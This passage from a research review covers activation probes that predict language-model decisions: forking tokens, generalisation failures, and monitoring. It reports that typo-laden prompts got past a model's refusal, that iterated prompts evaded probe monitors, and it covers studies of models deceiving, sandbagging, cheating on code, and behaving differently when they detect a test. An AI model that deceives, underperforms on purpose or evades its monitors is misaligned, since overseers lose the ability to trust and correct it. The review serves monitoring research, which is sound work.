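The variation is concentrated in certain requests. On average, the most common label covered 57 percent of replies to requests about copyrighted text and 99 percent of replies to the few requests about self-harm. Gondil found almost no requests that a model refused about half the time, but had only one reply per wording. Larsen collected 20 replies to the same wording and found that for 7.9 percent of requests, the most common label covered only 40 to 60 percent of replies.

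The ceiling also depends on the temperature. For Llama it was 98.5 percent at temperature 0 and 92.6 percent at temperature 1. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, also found that higher temperatures in reasoning tasks spread a model's probability over more answers and made it settle on one later. A probe on the prompt's activations has no access to the temperature, because the sampling program applies it only after the last layer, so a probe fitted to replies at one temperature may give the wrong probabilities at another.

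Even at a temperature of zero, between 5 and 12 percent of Larsen's requests changed label across seeds. Some of this came from the labelling, but the models' output can also change. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the rounding in the arithmetic can depend on the batch. The same prompt can then produce slightly different scores, which matters when two tokens are nearly tied. At temperatures above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such differences had a significant effect on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect near 0 or 1.

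### Single tokens that change the outcome

These figures show that outcomes vary, but not where in a reply they diverge. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forking tokens, single tokens whose choice sharply changes the distribution of final outcomes. They studied GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

For each question, they followed these steps:

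1. Have the model write one answer, always taking the likeliest token. This is the base path.
2. At every position t in the base path, list the tokens w that had at least a 5 percent chance of coming next.
3. For each of these tokens, put it in place and sample 30 continuations to the end.
4. Use a second language model to extract the final answer from each continuation.

The shares of the different final answers after token w form an outcome distribution o(t, w). Averaging over the possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives the outcome distribution at position t:

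o(t) = Σ over w of P(w) · o(t, w)

The curve o(t) shows how likely each final answer is as the text grows along the base path. To find sudden shifts, Bigelow and colleagues reduced the curve to one number per position, the distance between o(t) and the starting distribution o(0). They then fitted a change-point model, which divides a series into stretches, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the number and positions of the breaks. The table shows how often the change-point model gave at least a 90 percent probability that an answer contained a break.

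| Task | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Answers with a break |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two endings | 7% |
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

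In one HotpotQA question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the base path named Mia Sara instead. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara.

Other forks occur at tokens with no obvious connection to the answer, such as spaces or punctuation marks. In one maths problem, an opening parenthesis led mostly to the answer $3,528, while a different token at the same place led mostly to $504. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely outcome at the start. The probability the model assigned to a token was almost unrelated to whether a fork occurred there.

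Some breaks come at unsurprising points. In LastLetter, MMLU and AQuA, many came near the end, where the model was writing the answer itself. In one physics question, for example, the outcome became certain when GPT-3.5 wrote the first digit of its result, which was 9 but could have been 8.

The actress question and the maths problem also show a danger in labelling prompts with a single reply at temperature zero. In both cases, the reply's answer was not the most common outcome when the researchers sampled from the start. A probe trained on such labels learns what the model does at temperature zero, which can differ from what it usually does when it samples.

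### Estimating the same curves with fewer samples

The method takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens for one base path. It also uses so few samples that noise can create spurious jumps. If half of the continuations after a single next token end in a given answer, an estimate from 30 of them has a standard error of 0.09.

To reduce the computation needed, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, first measured the curves with many more samples. They used two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 MMLU questions and sampled 200 continuations per candidate token, or 1,000 for two questions. Most of the jitter disappeared, leaving long smooth stretches with a few sharp breaks. The noise shrank in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of samples, as expected if the continuations were independent draws from a fixed distribution. Many of the small jumps in earlier curves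 were therefore probably sampling noise rather than a sign that the model is sensitive to every token.

Neighbouring positions within a smooth stretch have nearly the same outcome distribution, so samples from one can help estimate the others. The method finds the breaks between stretches, then averages the counts at nearby positions within each stretch, giving more weight to closer ones. When the researchers sampled at every fourth token, smoothing made 5 continuations per candidate about as informative as 25 without it, and 30 as informative as about 100. In one example, a smoothed curve from 1 percent of the samples closely matched the curve from all of them, including its forks.

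Smoothing still improved the estimates around moderate forks but made them slightly worse around the largest ones (in 21 questions), where better estimates would be most useful. Sampling only every 16 tokens effectively missed the forks. The tests covered only multiple-choice questions and fairly short answers.

### Can activations replace the resampling?

If activations at a token contain the outcome distribution, a probe could estimate it without sampling any continuations. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested this on Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using ten algebra questions. They trained linear probes to predict the whole distribution o(t) from the activation at token t and scored each forecast f with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

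loss = Σ over answers a of o(a) ln( o(a) / f(a) )

The loss is zero when the forecast matches the distribution exactly. The probe's loss was 0.11, compared with 0.85 for a forecast that put all the probability on the most common answer. A probe on the activations of another model, Gemma 2 2B, had a loss of 0.19 when that model read the same text. Llama's activations therefore seem to contain some information about its own future answers that is harder to get from the text.

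The experiment is small, and the researchers tested the probes on new tokens rather than new questions. Since o(t) changes little between most neighbouring tokens, a probe could do well by identifying which answer a token comes from and roughly where in the answer it falls. Both probes had this advantage, so the gap between them is better evidence than the low loss. But Gemma is a smaller model, and a stronger model reading the text might close the gap.

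Zur and colleagues also tested when steering can change the answer. They built a difference-of-means direction from 500 runs that ended in a target answer and 500 that did not. They started steering at different points in the base path and measured how much more often the model reached the target answer than without steering.

In one question about the resale of a book, the unsteered response commits to a wrong answer, a 3 percent loss, when the model writes the word "loss". Steering towards the correct answer, a 3 percent profit, worked fairly well until that word and hardly at all afterwards. Across four questions, steering success and the unsteered probability of the target answer had an average correlation of 0.64 on logarithmic scales. The model was unsure on these questions from the start, giving its most common answer in only four to six of ten runs. On such questions, at least, the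 model can still reach either answer until it writes the word that commits it to one. After that, steering has to overcome the text already written.

### Reading at the prompt and reading later

Before the program samples a token, the outcome distribution o(t) is the average of the distributions that could follow, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose a model will say "yes" with probability 0.6, and its answer largely depends on one upcoming token. The program has a 0.6 probability of sampling a token that raises the chance of "yes" to 0.95, and a 0.4 probability of sampling one that lowers it to 0.075. The average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.6.

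Just before the fork, no forecast can be right more than 60 percent of the time. Just after it, the ceiling rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.925, or 94 percent. On average, the ceiling never falls as the text grows, because each new token can only add information about the outcome. A forecast made at the prompt is useful because it comes early, but it can give only the odds of each branch. A later forecast can be far more accurate, but by then the text may reveal the branch, so comparing the forecast with a text-only predictor matters even more.

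The prompt may still determine which answers the model considers. Scalena and colleagues ran GPT-OSS 20B several times on the same maths problems and compared the answers it held with some confidence before its final one. For a typical pair of runs, 71 percent of these intermediate answers appeared in both. They also trained probes to detect when a model has settled on its final answer. In new solutions from the same set of problems, the probes triggered too early in 2 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the model. Stopping when the probe triggered saved a median of 35 to 55 percent of the reasoning.

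The same limit applies to forecasts of a number, such as reply length. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, had Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answer each maths problem in a set ten times. The length of one reply differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, which is roughly the smallest error a forecast from the prompt could have. Their linear probe at the end of the prompt had an error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the dataset's median length. The probe therefore achieved about 69 percent of the possible improvement over that guess.

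Merzouk and colleagues then trained a probe to estimate the number of tokens remaining at every point in the reply. They compared it with a countdown that starts at the length predicted from the prompt and subtracts one per token. The probe was more accurate by over one token in 13 of 20 model-dataset combinations, so activations during the reply often contain new information about its length. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. The increase could reflect the extra work to come, or the probe may have learned to associate that word with longer replies.

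### How accurate must a predictor be?

In Newcomb's problem, even a weak forecast can matter a great deal. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis in 1969. An agent faces a closed box and an open box that contains $1,000. It can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor has already studied the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

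| Agent's choice | Forecast: closed box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Let a be the predictor's hit rate among agents who take one box, and b its hit rate among agents who take both. The expected payoffs are

one box: a × 1,000,000

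both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − b) × 1,000,000

Taking one box pays more when

a + b > 1.001

If the two hit rates are equal, each has to exceed only 50.05 percent. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a predictor qualifies. If 95 percent of agents take one box, a predictor that always forecasts one box is right 95 percent of the time, but it doesn't qualify because its hit rates are 1 for one-boxers and 0 for two-boxers, which sum to 1. Always forecasting both boxes fails for the same reason. A predictor that is right 51 percent of the time for each choice qualifies, although its overall accuracy is only 51 percent.

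If a model always receives the same prompt, a probe at the end of that prompt always gives the same forecast, so it cannot qualify even if sampling makes the model's choice vary from run to run. The forecasts can track the choices only if the prompts differ or the predictor reads the activations later, after the runs have diverged. In the earlier example, let p be the chance of taking one box. If the probe forecasts one box only on the prompts with p = 0.95, its hit rates are about 0.70 and 0.84, which sum to about 1.55. But this calculation pools both kinds of prompt. For an agent that knew which kind it had received, the forecast would be constant, and the sum would be 1.

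Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the closed box. They assign the same probability m to the million whichever action the agent takes, so the closed box is worth m × 1,000,000 and both boxes are worth $1,000 more. They therefore see no reason to leave the open box behind, whatever the predictor's hit rate. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher Lewis argued that two separated prisoners who must each decide whether to inform on the other face two Newcomb problems side by side. He considered informing rational, which corresponds to taking both boxes.

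## Do the readouts work on new kinds of choice?

Sampling limits how well a probe can predict decisions, even when the test prompts closely resemble the training prompts. Anyone relying on a probe would also need it to work on prompts that have new wording, come from a new source or topic, are much longer, give the model a new character to play, or pose a new type of decision.

Most large tests of such changes use probes that classify the input, for example as a malicious or harmless request, so they are only indirect evidence about probes that forecast the model's own behaviour. Rewording a malicious request doesn't make it harmless, so a probe for malice should classify both versions the same way. But the rewording may change whether the model refuses, in which case a refusal probe's forecast should change too.

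### New wording, typing errors and rounding

Ding and Zhang's probes lost much of their accuracy when the same questions were phrased differently. Much smaller changes can also reduce accuracy. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to detect malicious messages from users. They then added typos, such as a neighbouring key or a misplaced capital, changing 3.3 characters per message on average. They set the threshold so that a linear probe on the message's last token wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages. The probe caught 97.4 percent of malicious messages before the typos were added and 85.4 percent after. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting AUROC alone would have hidden most of the drop in detection.

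A typo rotates the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect falls below 15 percent of its original size within about ten tokens. For a probe that reads only the last token, typos near the end of the message therefore do the most harm. Probes that combined all the tokens lost at most 0.5 points of detection, but they lost between 3.8 and 16.8 points when David and colleagues put typos in every second word.

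A forecaster needs to know whether the typos also change the model's reply. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare three models' replies to clean and mistyped prompts. With light errors, it judged the replies substantively the same in 82 to 96 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the kind of request. With a typo in every second word, the range fell to 50 to 76 percent. In one case, Llama refused outright to help someone break into the Pentagon, but when the same request was full of typos, it declined and then described the building's security measures.

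Rounding differences between batches, which can change a model's output, also alter its activations slightly, even on identical text. To measure the effect, Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews or detect spam, each under one batch size and numerical precision, and ran them under others. At the end of the prompt, 0.076 percent of classifications changed. During the reply, 12.9 percent changed where the generated text had diverged, and 0.12 to 0.15 percent changed where it had not.

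Rounding therefore hardly affects a probe that reads the prompt, but it can affect the behaviour the probe is meant to predict. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size changed the first token of the reply in 2.1 percent of cases. By the twentieth token, the two runs had different tokens in 25 percent of cases. Khatri's models always chose the most likely token, so sampling did not cause these differences.

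### New datasets

David and colleagues built their training data from 29 public datasets with 168,440 messages in total. The probe reached its AUROC of 0.998 on unseen messages from the same 29 datasets. For a harder test, they trained the probe on 28 datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on a new dataset | Accuracy on new datasets |
|---|---|---|
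| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 77.5% |
| Linear, average of the last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network, average of all tokens | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Attention | 0.918 | 81.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 82.1% |

The accuracies cover all the datasets, but the AUROC column averages over only the seven that contain both malicious and harmless messages. The AUROC of 0.918 is therefore the best result from five designs on a quarter of the datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the last-token probe caught 38.9 percent of malicious messages in new datasets, compared with 97.4 percent in familiar ones, even though the researchers reset the threshold for each dataset.

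The probes failed completely in some cases, which the averages don't show. One dataset consists of harmless conversations about using software tools, and all five probes flagged more than 97 percent of it as malicious. Scores also shifted from one dataset to the next. When the researchers pooled the seven datasets and ranked all the messages together, the attention probe's AUROC dropped from 0.918 to 0.810. A threshold that works for one source of messages may therefore be badly wrong for another.

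### New subjects

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting more directly by predicting whether a model would answer a question correctly. For each of six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they recorded the activation at the last token of each trivia question, before the model had written anything, and built a difference-of-means probe from the questions the model went on to get right and wrong. They then applied the probe to other kinds of question. For comparison, they trained a classifier on embeddings of the same trivia questions, which contain only information from the text. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

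| Questions | Probe | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| One-step arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School maths word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text-only classifier beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models, but the probe did better on people and cities in all six. The classifier seems to have learned patterns specific to trivia, so a comparison on familiar data can favour the wrong method. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama's stated confidence predicted its success at one-step arithmetic better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.835.

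The probe scored near chance on the word problems, however many trivia questions it was trained on. It needed only about 2,560 questions to match its performance with the full set of 48,540. The activations do contain some relevant information, because probes trained on word problems predicted success on other word problems reasonably well. But the direction that predicts success at recalling facts doesn't predict success at multi-step mathematics.

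Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues think the trivia direction may represent confidence. When a model replied "I don't know", the question usually had a very low score. Some of the wrong answers with the highest scores were near misses, such as 1892 for the birth year of A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. Confidence of this kind might be a poor predictor of success on word problems, because a model can find every sentence familiar and still make a mistake in the working.

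Gilg and colleagues' preference probes, which forecast choices rather than success, kept most of their accuracy on topics missing from their training data.

### Longer inputs and new characters

In Google's work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues trained cyberattack probes on short prompts and found that existing designs did poorly on long ones. A probe that averages over tokens can miss a harmful request in a long document. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a 40-token message, the average is 2. In a 10,000-token document containing the same request, the average is about −0.99, so the probe classifies the document as harmless. Attention probes can give more weight to the important tokens, but Kramár and colleagues found that theirs raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

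Their alternative, called MultiMax, first passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get a list of numbers y(j). Several learned directions v(k) then each score every token, and the probe adds up the highest score for each direction:

score = Σ over k of max over j of v(k) · y(j)

In the example, the highest score is 5 whatever the document's length. Another design averages the scores in every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence. These changes improved results on long prompts, but jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and conversations with several turns remained partly unsolved. None of the techniques did much against attackers who kept changing their prompts until one got past the probe.

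Most of the evidence on new characters comes from preference probes. These probes partly followed characters set up by a prompt, but they failed on a Qwen model that Gilg and colleagues had retrained to behave like a sadist.

### Why a probe fails on new data

Many directions can fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on other data. Suppose we want to predict whether a model will call a search tool, and each activation has only two numbers. The number m is high when the model lacks a fact it needs, which makes it call the tool. The number d is high when the request mentions a date, which has no effect on the choice. In the training data, the requests that need a search are exactly the ones that mention a date, so m and d always match.

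| Prompt | m | d | m + d | Calls the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Training 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Training 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Training 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| New 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| New 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| New 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | No |
| New 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | No |

On the training prompts, probes that read m, d or m + d all separate the two groups perfectly. On the new prompts, the m probe is still perfect (AUROC 1), the d probe gets every prompt wrong (AUROC 0), and the m + d probe gives every prompt the same score (AUROC 0.5). The usual methods choose m + d. The difference of means is (2.5, 2.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (2, 2), and a logistic probe with a penalty on its weights also treats m and d equally, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

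This can happen much more easily with real activations. With 4,000 numbers per activation and 500 training prompts, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels, including random ones. The way researchers collect data also creates links like the one between m and d. In David and colleagues' collection, 22 of the 29 datasets contain only harmless or only malicious messages. A probe that identified which dataset a message came from would classify nearly all the messages in those 22 correctly without detecting malice. Esakkiraja and colleagues' tool-call probes may have had a similar shortcut on one of their benchmarks.

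Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found evidence that a probe can miss information that a model's activations contain. They trained a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama to tell deceptive replies from honest ones in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on two datasets about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on each of these datasets reached between 0.87 and 0.95, even when limited to 100 directions taken from the role-playing data. So the role-playing data contained useful directions, but the probe trained on it had learned the wrong combination of them. All of these probes read completed replies, so they detect deception rather than forecast it.

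### What helps

More varied training data can break the link between the target and a surface feature. In the toy example, adding one new prompt with a high m and a low d would make a logistic probe favour m. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on each of their other datasets, and those trained on trivia questions, which covered the widest range of subjects, transferred best overall. Kramár and colleagues concluded that they needed both a better design and training on several kinds of prompt.

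Researchers can also choose examples that make a shortcut fail. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a false claim because the user believes it. If every honest reply in the data had contradicted the user, the probes could have detected agreement instead of sycophancy. So in 29 percent of the honest examples, the user is right and the model agrees.

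David and colleagues compared two remedies for typing errors. Training the last-token probe on messages with random typos raised its detection of mistyped malicious messages from 85.4 to 93.8 percent. The second remedy adds about 30 neutral tokens after the user's message and reads the activation at the end of them, where the effect of a typo has mostly faded. A probe trained at that position caught 98.7 percent of the mistyped messages. The added tokens are removed before the model replies. This method solved most of the problem with typos, but on new datasets from unfamiliar sources it raised detection only from 38.9 to 47.2 percent.

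Yoo and Skapars tried limiting which directions a probe can use. They took the top 100 principal components of the role-playing data, the directions along which its activations vary most. From these, they added components to the probe one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved its score on the new dataset. Between 8 and 15 components were enough to raise the AUROC by 0.22 on the harder insider-trading dataset and by 0.23 on sandbagging. This procedure needs labelled examples from the new dataset, so it shows that such gains are possible but can't be used on unseen data.

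They also tested a version that needs no new data. A language model read the role-playing examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described how they differed, and rated how well that difference would carry over to other situations. Training the probe on only the 19 components that twice received the highest rating raised the AUROC on insider trading from 0.706 to 0.881. The gain was smallest on sandbagging, where the original probe had done worst, with the AUROC rising from 0.606 to 0.662.

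A system can also pass uncertain cases to a stronger classifier. Kramár and colleagues accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and otherwise had a language model classify the prompt. The language model read about 8 percent of prompts, and the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide. To forecast a model's decisions, a second language model could read the prompt and predict what the first will do, but this may not work as well when the text gives few clues.

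No single probe design is best for every behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio compared probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, all on one model. Logistic probes were better than difference-of-means probes at detecting deception and high stakes, but worse at detecting sycophancy. The best layer and the best way of combining tokens also varied. Someone who wants to forecast a new kind of choice therefore needs examples of that choice to settle these details.

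### Choices unlike any in the training data

None of the studies described so far trains a probe on one type of decision, such as whether to call a tool, and tests its forecasts on an unrelated type, such as whether to accept a bet. Two come fairly close. Son and colleagues' probes transferred well from safety refusals to refusals caused by missing knowledge, but poorly the other way. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a direction from stories about everyday tasks, and it gave some warning of cheating on code, but only in runs they had aligned afterwards.

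There is some reason to hope for a more general readout. Gilg and colleagues' preference direction also responded to truth and affected refusals, so it may represent something broader than a preference for certain tasks. But the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to models' choices did not predict the models' effort, so a readout that predicts one expression of a preference may fail to predict another.

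None of these studies tests dilemmas like Newcomb's problem, in which the model is told that something has predicted its choice. The toy example shows one way a probe could fail there. Suppose each activation has a third number, t, which is 1 when the prompt mentions a predictor and 0 otherwise. If no training prompt mentions one, t is always 0 in training, so the difference of means gives it a weight of zero, as does a logistic probe with a penalty on its weights. The probe would then make the same forecast with or without the predictor, even if mentioning it changed the model's choice. In real activations, mentioning a predictor would probably also change numbers that the probe does use, and the forecast might move in either direction.

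A direct test could use pairs of prompts that offer the same options and payoffs, where only one prompt in each pair includes a predictor of the model's choice. Researchers would train a probe on ordinary choices, freeze it, and check whether its forecasts change between the two versions when the model's choices do. They would need many samples per prompt to estimate the chance of each choice, and a baseline that forecasts choices from the prompt text alone. The dilemmas would also have to vary enough that the model doesn't always choose the same way. The standard form of Newcomb's problem would be a poor test of new kinds of choice, because a model's training data probably includes many discussions of it.

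Telling the model the forecast itself creates another difficulty, because the forecast becomes part of the prompt. Let g(q) be the chance that the model takes one box after reading that a probe gives this a probability of q. The announced forecast is accurate only if

g(q) = q

If g changes smoothly with q, at least one such value exists. But if the announcement can only be "one box" or "both boxes", a model that always does the opposite will make every announcement wrong, however much its activations reveal. Newcomb's predictor avoids this by keeping its forecast secret until after the choice.

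A model may also recognise an invented dilemma as a test. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their descriptions of activations to find cases where the model treated a situation as an evaluation without saying so. If a model chooses differently when it detects a test, a probe that predicts its choices in the laboratory may not predict them elsewhere.

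*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) reports that tools for translating activations into text already support some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models. The company's interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has moved towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because written reasoning may be becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
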